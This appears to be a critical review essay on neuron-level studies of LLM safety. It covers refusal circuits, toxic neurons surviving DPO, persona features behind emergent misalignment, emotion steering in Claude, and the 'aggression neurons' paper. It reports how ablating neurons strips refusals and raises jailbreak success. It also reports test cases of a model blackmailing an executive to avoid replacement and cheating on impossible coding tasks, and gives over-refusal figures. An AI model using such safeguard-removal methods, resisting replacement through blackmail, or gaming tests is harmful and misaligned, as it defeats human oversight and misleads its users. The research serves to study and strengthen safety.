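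With every feed-forward neuron outside the circuits set to zero, the refusal rate on a sample of harmful BeaverTails requests was 100%. With the circuits removed instead, it was 0%. Yu and colleagues describe the circuits as functionally complete, but they tested the isolated circuits only on harmful requests. The test shows that these neurons can produce refusals, but it doesn't show whether they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a circuit that produced a refusal to every request would also have scored 100%.

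The removal experiment gives stronger evidence because it leaves over 99% of the feed-forward neurons in place. The researchers zeroed the circuit and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each matrix.

| Model | Refusals: intact | Circuit removed | Random removed | Attack success: intact | Circuit removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
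| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

Removing the circuit nearly eliminated refusals in all three models. The models could still write text that a separate classifier judged harmful, so removal had not simply broken them. For Llama and Mistral, the comparison with random neurons strongly supports the choice of circuit.

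The result for Qwen is less clear. Removing the circuit raised its attack success rate by 56 percentage points, but random removal alone raised it from 32.7% to 64.2%, more than half as large an increase. Without this control, a reader would attribute the full increase to the circuit. Yu and colleagues say in their main text that the increases under random removal are "much smaller", which describes the Qwen result poorly. They also made only one random draw per model, and another draw might have done much less damage to Qwen, or more.

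### Training only the circuit

Ordinary safety training can change weights throughout a model, including weights that matter for other tasks. Yu and colleagues suspected that this causes part of the alignment tax, so they tried changing only the refusal circuit. They used a common fine-tuning method called LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an update as the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. They then multiplied the update by the circuit's mask $M$:

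$$W' = W + M B A$$

$M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron, so training can change only the circuit's rows. The training examples and the loss are the same as before. As a control, the researchers also trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

Yu and colleagues also compared a third way of choosing neurons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Yiran Zhao, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied harmfulness directions, had proposed training only "safety-specific" neurons. In Yu and colleagues' version, a program ranks the neurons in each layer for every harmful prompt in a collection, then keeps the neurons that rank near the top for all the prompts. The table gives results after supervised training on refusals.

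| Neurons trained | Llama, attack success | Llama, harmless requests refused | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 34.0% | 5.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 28.4% |
| Random set | 18.9% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| Safety-specific neurons | 0.0% | 86.4% | 4.4% | 42.0% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% |

Training the safety-specific neurons made Llama refuse most harmless requests in XSTest and lowered its score on school mathematics from 50.3% to 31.5%. A neuron that is active on every harmful prompt may be active on nearly every prompt, which would explain why changing it affects so much else. *Tripwire* (2026) similarly objects that earlier ways of finding safety neurons can select neurons that are only correlated with safety or are important for the model in general.

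Training the circuit reduced attack success with little over-refusal, and it beat training random neurons by 7 to 15 percentage points on average over four training runs. But training random neurons also caused little over-refusal, so much of the low over-refusal comes from changing fewer weights. With DPO on Qwen, both methods brought attack success to zero, and training random neurons caused less over-refusal (8.0%, against 17.6% for the circuit).

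XSTest also contains harmful requests worded like its harmless ones, and all three models complied with more of these after circuit training than after ordinary supervised training. Llama complied with 62.0% after circuit training and 50.5% after ordinary training, and Qwen with 47.5% and 30.5%. Some of the reduction in over-refusal therefore comes from the models refusing difficult requests less often in general.

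### Why setting neurons to zero can mislead

Most of these experiments, like those on aggression neurons, mask neurons by setting them to zero, which may be a very unusual value for them. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on harmless requests and 2.3 on harmful ones. Only the difference of 0.3 could help the model distinguish them. Setting the neuron to zero also removes the other 2.0, a nearly constant contribution that later layers received throughout training. If the model then stops refusing, it may be because it lost this constant part.

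Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, avoided this problem in a study of ten vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They replaced each neuron's value with its average over a set of safe requests:

$$\hat a_u = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}} a_u(x)$$

In the example, the neuron's activation would go from 2.3 to 2.0. The intervention tests what the model would have done if this neuron had responded as it does to a safe request. It kept the model close to its normal state, changing the overall size of the activations by less than 0.5% on average.

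Even a small change to an unrelated neuron can affect the output slightly. Li and colleagues therefore made the same replacement in 300 control neurons, chosen from outside the pool of candidates but spread across the layers in the same way. For each neuron they measured $\Delta_u$, the average drop in the probability that the model would begin its answer with a refusal, over 250 harmful requests. They compared the candidates with the controls using

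$$Z_u = \frac{\Delta_u - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drop among the controls. Because they tested many candidates, some would exceed any fixed threshold by luck, so they also applied a correction meant to limit false discoveries to 5% of the neurons they accepted.

In each model, between 48 and 130 neurons, about 0.01% of the total, passed the test for written requests. Replacing their values lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate collection. In seven of the ten models, the ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 2%. When the researchers repeated the search with harmful images, they found at most nine neurons per model, and replacing their values had no consistent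 effect on new tests.

A single search would have missed many of the neurons for written requests. When one neuron stops contributing, others can partly take over, which researchers call self-repair. Li and colleagues therefore fixed the neurons from the first search at their safe averages and searched again, then repeated the process once. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three searches found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first search found 38% to 78% of the neurons found in total.

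Replacing these neurons' values may sometimes remove only the usual wording of a refusal. In some models, stock phrases such as "I cannot" became much rarer, but a judge that read the whole answer still found nearly as many refusals. This risk is greater when researchers select neurons by their effect on the first token, where safety training has most of its effect.

### Many sets that can produce refusal

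Yu and colleagues ran their search several times on the same version of Llama and got a different circuit each time. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.26, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their neurons and differ in the rest. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance.

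Some of the disagreement may come from the search itself, which lasted only 50 updates in the removal experiments. The researchers also followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training, and the overlap between successive circuits fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78. These figures probably overstate the circuit's stability, because each new search started from the previous result.

Chen and colleagues reported the opposite result, with over 95% overlap between the safety neurons from five training runs. But they measured which neurons change most when the same base model goes through the same training, and that ranking can be stable even if other neurons could do the same job. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that a stable ranking may not identify causes. One of the most stable rankings they tested ordered neurons by average activation. When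 they removed neurons chosen by this ranking to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse hateful requests more often, its refusal rate fell from 48.8% to 12.4%.

Better methods for choosing neurons did increase refusals in that study. Eswar and colleagues zeroed matrix rows, including some in the attention step, that seemed to promote compliance with harmful requests more than compliance with harmless ones. The table compares one such method with zeroing random rows from the same layers, averaged over three draws.

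| Category of harmful request | Refused after removing chosen rows | Refused after removing random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |

The chosen rows clearly mattered, but a second method also made the model refuse, and its top choices overlapped with the first method's by only 3% to 6%. On a harder test, the edited models refused 57% to 88% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 30%. Removing the large number of rows needed for medical requests destroyed much of the model's general ability.

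Eswar and colleagues distinguish several claims that the term "safety neurons" can conflate. A set of neurons is sufficient if changing it produces the effect, and specific if changing random neurons in the same layers does not. Neither property shows that the set is necessary or the only one that would work. Their experiments support sufficiency and specificity, but the low overlap between sets counts against uniqueness.

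Several circuits could each produce refusals even though refusal almost disappeared when Yu and colleagues removed just one. The circuits share many neurons, so removing one also damages the others. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would leave a model that complies.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) uses this flexibility as a defence. Its method disables the neurons that contribute most to refusal and trains the rest of the network to refuse without them. It also switches off other neurons at random during training, so that refusal does not depend on another small group. An attacker with the weights could then no longer rely on removing one fixed set of neurons.

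The evidence so far fits the hypothesis that many neurons can contribute to a few related refusal directions. This would explain why different searches find different neurons and why each set still has a specific effect. To test this directly, researchers could measure whether the different circuits found in one model write along the same directions. They could also remove the neurons the circuits share, separately remove the ones they don't, and compare the effects with those of removing many randomly drawn sets of neurons.

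## What preference training does to neurons that produce toxic text

A model pre-trained on a lot of abusive text has components that help it produce abuse. Preference training could remove these components, or it could leave them in place and stop them from activating. If they remain, a jailbreak or further fine-tuning may reactivate them. The neuron-level evidence mostly concerns toxic language, such as insults, slurs and obscenities, rather than help with harmful tasks.

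### Toxic neurons that survive training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such components in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 medium, a small, old OpenAI model. This is Andrew Lee's team, not the one that announced the aggression neurons. They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe takes the last layer's residual stream as input, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction $t$ that points towards toxic text. The researchers ranked every neuron $u$ by how closely its direction $w_u$ lines up with $t$, and kept the top 128.

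Many of these neurons are easy to interpret. Comparing $w_u$ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in GPT-2 promotes obscenities, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

To check that the directions mattered, the researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, and scored the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 1. The average was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of one neuron's direction from the residual stream lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. But they subtracted a fixed amount regardless of how active the neuron was, so the experiment tests the direction and doesn't show how much toxic text that neuron normally causes.

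They then trained the models with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one deliberately toxic. GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.208, and Llama's fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Yet the weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version.

What changed was how often the toxic neurons activated. Let $k_u$ be the row of $W_1$ that determines when neuron $u$ activates, and $\delta$ the difference that training makes to the residual stream before it reaches that neuron. In GPT-2,

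$$a_u^{\text{before}} = f(k_u\cdot h), \qquad a_u^{\text{after}} \approx f\big(k_u\cdot (h+\delta)\big)$$

If $k_u\cdot h$ is 2 and $k_u\cdot\delta$ is −2.5, the neuron's input drops to −0.5 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. The shift $\delta$ came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them nominally inactive. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a small negative value instead of exactly zero, so even these neurons add a little to the shift. The change was simpler in Llama-2, where each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, and both values shrank for the toxic neurons.

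Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. When they reactivated seven toxic neurons out of about 98,000 in the trained GPT-2, its toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its score before DPO. A similar test on Llama-2 raised its score from 0.138 to at most 0.244, which undid just under half of the improvement. The paper therefore overstates the Llama-2 result when it describes both models as reverting to their toxic behaviour.

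The reactivation test is good evidence that the toxic neurons still work, but much weaker evidence that DPO succeeds mainly by reducing their activation. Increasing the activation of a neuron that promotes swear words should produce swearing whether or not that neuron played much part in DPO's effect.

### How much of the effect the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested directly whether DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three newer models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. They then took the 256 neurons in each original model that were most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, and set each one to its average activation after DPO. If lowering activations explains DPO's effect, this patched model should produce almost as little toxic text as the trained one.

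It was not. The table gives toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows the effect of patching every neuron whose change under DPO pushed away from toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the reduction from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that pushed away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
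| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The estimated share depends on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, put it at 31.8% by adding up projections onto the probe instead of patching. Under both methods, most of the effect comes from elsewhere.

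To find out where, the researchers added up what all the neurons contribute. Because the weights hardly change, the change in what the feed-forward blocks write along the toxicity direction is roughly

$$\sum_u \big(a_u^{\text{after}}-a_u^{\text{before}}\big)\,(\hat t^\top w_u)$$

where $\hat t$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. A neuron that points towards toxicity lowers this sum by becoming less active, and a neuron that points away lowers it by becoming more active. Between 52% and 58% of neurons in each model changed in a way that lowered the sum, and the rest raised it. The reduction is what was left after these changes had largely cancelled. To see how that can outweigh a few specialised neurons, suppose that 239,000 of Llama's neurons each write 0.001 less along the direction and the other 220,000 each write 0.001 more. The net change is −19, and 256 toxic neurons would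 each have to write 0.074 less to match it.

Yang and colleagues sort neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Every neuron must fit one of these groups, so they are categories, not four separate mechanisms. The last column of the table is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose neurons whose changes lowered toxicity and left out those whose changes raised it. This probably explains why patching beat DPO itself in two models.

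Their last experiment is more convincing because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. In each model before DPO, they adjusted the activations of about 55% of the neurons by 1%, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The toxicity scores were 0.203 for GPT-2, 0.241 for Llama, 0.216 for Gemma and 0.125 for Mistral, at least as low as after DPO in every case. However, the models became somewhat worse at reproducing the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

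In both studies, the toxic neurons survive training and DPO makes small changes throughout the network, perhaps because the KL penalty discourages large ones. Lee and colleagues think these changes reduce toxicity mainly by keeping the toxic neurons from activating. Yang and colleagues think the changes directly steer the model away from toxic text, and that the toxic neurons contribute little. Lee and colleagues' explanation fits GPT-2 best and fits Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 very poorly.

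Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disruption anywhere in the model might bring them back. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which a handful of examples undid safety training. But both teams trained base models only to avoid toxic continuations of encyclopedia sentences. A company's full safety training covers far more and might change a model more deeply.

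### Directions for malicious characters

Swear words are a small part of aggression, and a threat can be polite. Researchers who study broader traits have mostly looked for directions in the residual stream. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts one for "evil", which it defines as actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice.

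OpenAI researchers found directions of this kind while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving maliciously in general. In one experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

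To see what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i$ is how active it is. The researchers' dictionary had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, and steered GPT-4o with each one by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream at every token. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, is active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In both cases they kept incoherent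 answers to at most 10%, so the change in behavior was not just a result of damaging the model.

The toxic persona feature is also very active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. Role-play attacks might work partly by activating this feature, although its activity doesn't prove that it causes the jailbreaks to succeed.

After supervised training on incorrect advice, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training seems to have done little about whatever the incorrect advice amplified. Safety training did give some protection when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, where the version without it became more misaligned.

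The kind of misconduct varied across the ten features. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). One feature in Gemma 3 27B, active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad examples. The researchers selected about 30 promising features per model, but only a fifth of them caused any misalignment.

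The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool. The best rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. This control shows that the choice of feature matters, but it leaves out Gemma 3, which had the largest effect. The features that were best at causing misalignment were not reliably the best at removing it. Subtracting the top feature in Qwen or Gemma 2 did not consistently correct the misaligned models.

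### Anger in a frontier model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations of anger and other emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed components that also varied in neutral text. This gave a direction that represents the concept of the emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

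The "angry" direction was active while Claude considered a request to get more money out of young, low-income gamblers and, in training transcripts, when Claude refused to design features that exploit children. This complicates any plan to suppress the direction, because a representation of anger can accompany a refusal. These observations don't show whether it helps cause the refusal.

Steering Claude with anger made it harsher towards users, but had a less consistent effect on worse conduct. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a little anger raised the rate, but adding more lowered it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. The angrier model would therefore look safer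 if judged only by its blackmail rate. Desperation had a larger effect, raising the rate to 72% at a moderate strength, while calm at the same strength lowered it to zero.

Steering Claude towards desperation also made it cheat much more often on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, sometimes with reasoning that read as entirely calm.

Experiments on smaller models give cruder results. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards hostility raised the corresponding activation in all nine models tested, but that doesn't show that the text became more hostile. An automatic toxicity score could count garbled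 profanity as aggression, so it matters whether anyone has read the output.

In its study, Anthropic also compared Claude with its base version at the point just before it replies. The patterns of emotional activity were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Post-training had reduced activity linked to spitefulness, obstinacy and enthusiasm, and increased activity linked to gloomier and more reflective states. As in the DPO results, training mostly changed how active existing representations were. The comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing in both models. In a shorter article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the representations in place and teach it to hide them.

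### Whether a neuron is the right unit

Neurons are practical to study because each is a fixed part of the model that other researchers can find again and edit, and some promote a recognisable kind of abuse. But as with refusal, different sets of neurons can produce the same push towards hostility. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons writing into a space of 1,024 dimensions, so their directions can't all be independent.

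The label "toxic neuron" also depends on treating toxicity as one thing. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity with three directions instead of one, most neurons in GPT-2 no longer fitted neatly into a group. A neuron could promote one kind of toxic language and suppress another. The persona features show the same problem on a larger scale, since different malicious characters misbehave in different ways.

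Directions seem a better unit than neurons for studying a trait like aggression, because shifting a model's activations along one direction can change its behavior across many subjects. But a few dozen neurons could account for most of the toxic persona feature or of Claude's anger. The patching results make this unlikely for toxic language in the larger models, but they don't rule it out for other traits. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work that traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads and changed a model's tone by intervening on them.

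Researchers who claim that a set of neurons governs aggression therefore need to do more than compare it with random neurons. They need to measure how much of the behaviour the set accounts for, and compare that with the effect of shifting activations along the whole direction by a similar amount.

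## The search for neurons that govern aggression

Jaewook Lee's team in South Korea, which introduced the term "aggression neurons", looked for neurons that activate far more on aggressive text than on peaceful text, or the reverse. They then altered thousands of these neurons at once in four chat models and counted aggressive answers. They ran none of the tests described above. They conclude that aggression neurons exist and are a weakness that RLHF does not fully block. Their experiments show that altering neurons can make one of the models much more willing to answer violent requests, but the evidence that these neurons govern aggression is weak.

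### How the researchers chose the neurons

To compare activations, Lee and colleagues built a large collection of aggressive text and another of peaceful text. For the aggressive collection, they took 574 harmful sentences from AdvBench and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write more like them. The model often refused, so they used a published jailbreak. They kept the million of the two million results that scored highest on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They built the peaceful collection in the same way from sentences about eight positive emotions, such as gratitude and pride, and kept the million with the lowest toxicity scores.

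They then ran each text through a model as if it were the model's reply to a user. The user asked for violent words and actions in the aggressive runs and for positive ones in the peaceful runs. The two sets of runs therefore differ in request, subject and writing style as well as in hostility, and a neuron could respond to any of these.

The score used for selection is called aggression activation probability entropy (AAPE). It adapts a measure that other researchers had used to find neurons specific to one language. Let $p_{u,a}$ be the share of aggressive tokens on which neuron $u$ has a value above zero, and $p_{u,n}$ the share of peaceful tokens. Then

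$$q_u = \frac{p_{u,a}}{p_{u,a}+p_{u,n}}, \qquad \mathrm{AAPE}_u = -q_u\log q_u-(1-q_u)\log(1-q_u)$$

AAPE ranges from zero, when the neuron activates on only one kind of text, to $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when it activates equally often on both. The researchers selected the neurons with the lowest scores.

Suppose one neuron activates on 12% of aggressive tokens and 3% of peaceful ones. Its $q_u$ is 0.8 and its AAPE is 0.50. Another activates on 0.3% of aggressive tokens and 12% of peaceful ones, which gives a $q_u$ of 0.024 and an AAPE of 0.11. The second neuron scores as more selective and would be chosen first, although it activates 40 times as often on peaceful text as on aggressive text.

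Entropy measures how one-sided a neuron is, but not which side it favours. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the lowest-scoring neurons are "aggression neurons" or "non-aggression neurons". But they don't describe separating the two groups before the experiments or report how many of each they altered.

The score also doesn't account for how often a neuron activates. A neuron that activates on one aggressive token in 100,000 and never on peaceful text gets a perfect score of zero, even though it could have little effect on most answers.

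Research on emotion in speech also suggests that entropy is a poor way to choose neurons. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared several selection methods in three models that accept audio. They silenced the 0.5% of neurons that each method linked most closely to one emotion, such as anger, and measured how well the model still recognised it. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that emotion than on the others.

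| Model | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by difference from the neuron's average | Chosen by margin over the next emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −1.0 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 |

In two of the three models, silencing the neurons chosen by entropy harmed recognition of the intended emotion no more than recognition of the others. The two better methods use the size of the difference between firing rates. They rank a neuron with rates of 12% and 3% far above one with rates of 0.001% and zero, while entropy ranks the second neuron higher. Recognising anger in a voice is a different task from writing an aggressive answer, so this result casts doubt on entropy as a selection score but doesn't show that aggression neurons don't exist.

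### What happened when they altered the neurons

Lee and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They altered between 1% and 10% of the neurons, either by masking them or by activating them (holding each one at its average value on aggressive text). They did this in the bottom, middle, top or all layers. Two methods, ten percentages and four groups of layers make about 80 settings per model.

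For every setting, the model answered 75 questions based on a psychological questionnaire about aggression. The questions concern betrayal, insults, injury and revenge, and some ask for the most extreme response or tell the model to ignore morality. It answered each question once, with no randomness in its choice of words, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer showed "aggression or harmful behavior".

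The paper reports percentages, which the table converts to the nearest whole number of answers. The last two columns are calculated from those numbers.

| Model | Aggressive answers, unaltered | Highest score in any setting | 95% interval for the highest score | Chance of such a maximum with no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 75 (3%) | 27 of 75 (36%) | 26% to 47% | Almost none |
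| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 75 (8%) | 14 of 75 (19%) | 11% to 29% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 75 (5%) | 11 of 75 (15%) | 8% to 24% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 of 75 (1%) | 4 of 75 (5%) | 2% to 13% | 77% |

The abstract says that in all the models, altering a small number of neurons can increase aggression "by up to 33%". That figure comes from Qwen, where aggression rose by 33 percentage points. It rose by 11, 10 and 4 points in the other models.

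With only 75 questions, a few answers can change a score noticeably. The unaltered Llama's rate of 8% has a 95% interval of 4% to 16%, which overlaps the interval for Llama's highest score. The ordinary intervals also make the highest scores look too certain, because each of those scores is the largest of about 80 results.

To see how much this selection matters, suppose that altering the neurons changed which questions drew an aggressive answer but not how many did on average. Each setting would then be a new draw of 75 answers at the unaltered rate. If a single setting has probability $s$ of reaching the reported maximum, the chance that at least one of 80 independent settings reaches it is

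$$1-(1-s)^{80}$$

For Llama, $s$ is about 0.0023, so the chance is 17%. Phi would more likely than not reach its reported maximum by luck. These figures are rough because neighbouring settings alter many of the same neurons, so the settings are not independent, which makes a high maximum less likely. But the unaltered rates are uncertain, and if Llama's true rate is above 8%, its maximum is less surprising.

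Averages are more informative here, because nobody picks them for being high. In Qwen's middle layers, the 20 settings averaged 21%, against 3% for the unaltered model, so the change in Qwen is real. Llama averaged 8% when the researchers altered its bottom layers, which the paper identifies as its weak point, and 7% when they altered all layers. Its unaltered rate was also 8%, so on average the alterations did not raise it. Mistral is harder to judge, but its score rose steeply when the researchers altered only 1% to 4% of the neurons in its middle layers, and a rise at several neighbouring settings is better evidence than one high score.

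The paper's title refers to "a few neurons", but the smallest alteration was to 1% of neurons, or about 4,600 in Llama if the percentage refers to the whole model. Qwen reached its highest score with about 8% masked, which is more than 10,000 neurons even if the percentage refers only to the middle layers. A set this large could have many functions besides aggression.

### Whether the neurons govern aggression

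If the neurons govern aggression, masking and activating them should have opposite effects. In Qwen, however, both raised the aggression score, masking to 36% and activation to more than 29%.

One possible explanation is that the selection did not test whether each neuron favours aggressive or peaceful text. Activation makes some sense for both kinds, because it puts each neuron in its average state on aggressive text. Masking silences both kinds. If the neurons that favour peaceful text restrain aggression and have a larger effect than the others, both interventions would raise the score. Much of the masking effect would then come from silencing neurons that keep the model peaceful, though the name "aggression neurons" suggests nearly the opposite role.

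The selected neurons may instead activate on violent requests because they help the model refuse them. If so, masking them would weaken refusal. Activating them could weaken it too, because they are set to their average values on texts in which the model appears to have already accepted a violent request. Holding them at those values might put the model partly in the state of having agreed, much as supplying the opening words of a harmful answer does. A simpler explanation is that altering thousands of neurons damages a refusal mechanism that is more fragile than the ability to write fluent text.

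Some emotion neurons pass this two-way test. When Zhao and colleagues silenced the neurons chosen by the two better methods, accuracy on the matching emotion fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. When they amplified the same neurons, it rose by 2 to 3 points. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that zeroing two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered a model's internal score for an emotion, and that zeroing up to 128 lowered it little further. The drop is in the expected direction, but the score measures the residual stream rather than the text the model writes.

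The results of masking are often harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by three of the same four researchers, found that accuracy after masking emotion neurons depended in a complicated way on the layers and the proportion masked. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* that traditional masking produces "counterintuitive phenomena" that make it hard to verify what neurons do.

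Lee and colleagues report no matched random control in their paper or its appendices. They cite Chen and colleagues' study of safety neurons, which did include one. The published version of that study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), also reports a statistical test comparing safety neurons with random neurons from the same layers. For every model and test set, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about one in a million or less.

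The control matters most for Qwen, the only model with a clear effect. Yu and colleagues found that zeroing random neurons in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B raised attack success by 31 percentage points, almost as much as the 33-point rise in the aggression score in this study. The two experiments used different versions of the model, different requests and different numbers of neurons, so their results are not directly comparable. But if masking random neurons in this study had raised the aggression score by 20 points, only the other 13 points would depend on having chosen aggression neurons.

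Random masking doesn't always do this much damage. *ACTR* (2026), a study of safety in models that reason in several languages, includes a matched random control. In Gemma4-12B, masking the chosen neurons raised the success rate of multilingual jailbreaks by 43.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the random ones. When the researchers masked larger sets, the models also got worse at mathematics, which suggests that the additional neurons supported reasoning in general.

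Another problem is that all the questions invite aggression, so a model can score higher by complying more often without becoming more hostile. The manipulated answers in the appendix look like compliance. They are calm, orderly lists of ways to harm an opponent, and some begin by disclaiming support for violence. Qwen's list puts legal action and assassination side by side under similar headings.

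The appendix also shows what the unaltered models wrote when a user told them to express their anger as strongly as possible. Llama produced a long tirade in capital letters about being treated as a toy. The tirade is much more hostile than the manipulated answers but much less dangerous, so a single label for aggression or harmful behaviour can't distinguish them.

A better test would include harmless questions, which the model has no reason to refuse. If the altered model insulted someone who asked for a soup recipe, the insult would be hard to explain as compliance. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes neurons that control refusal from neurons that carry harmful content, and tests the second kind on harmless prompts.

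Some of the printed examples are also unreliable. The manipulated answers attributed to Phi and Mistral are identical even though they respond to different questions, so at least one is probably a copying error. Several of Qwen's answers appear under the wrong question. These mistakes don't affect the scores directly, but they leave readers with less evidence about what the judge counted as aggression.

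The study also can't show what RLHF did to these neurons, because all four models had already gone through post-training and Lee and colleagues did not test the base versions. They show that someone who controls a model's internal computation can weaken its safe behaviour, at least in Qwen, but not that safety training left a distinct set of aggression neurons in place or that those neurons account for ordinary jailbreaks.

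### When altering neurons breaks the text

As Lee and colleagues altered more neurons, the aggression scores often peaked and then fell, which they attribute to complex interactions inside the models. At least one of the falls has a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen stopped writing coherent text. With 5% of its neurons activated, it wrote a structured plan for revenge, but with 10% activated, it wrote a few sentences and then only colons and line breaks.

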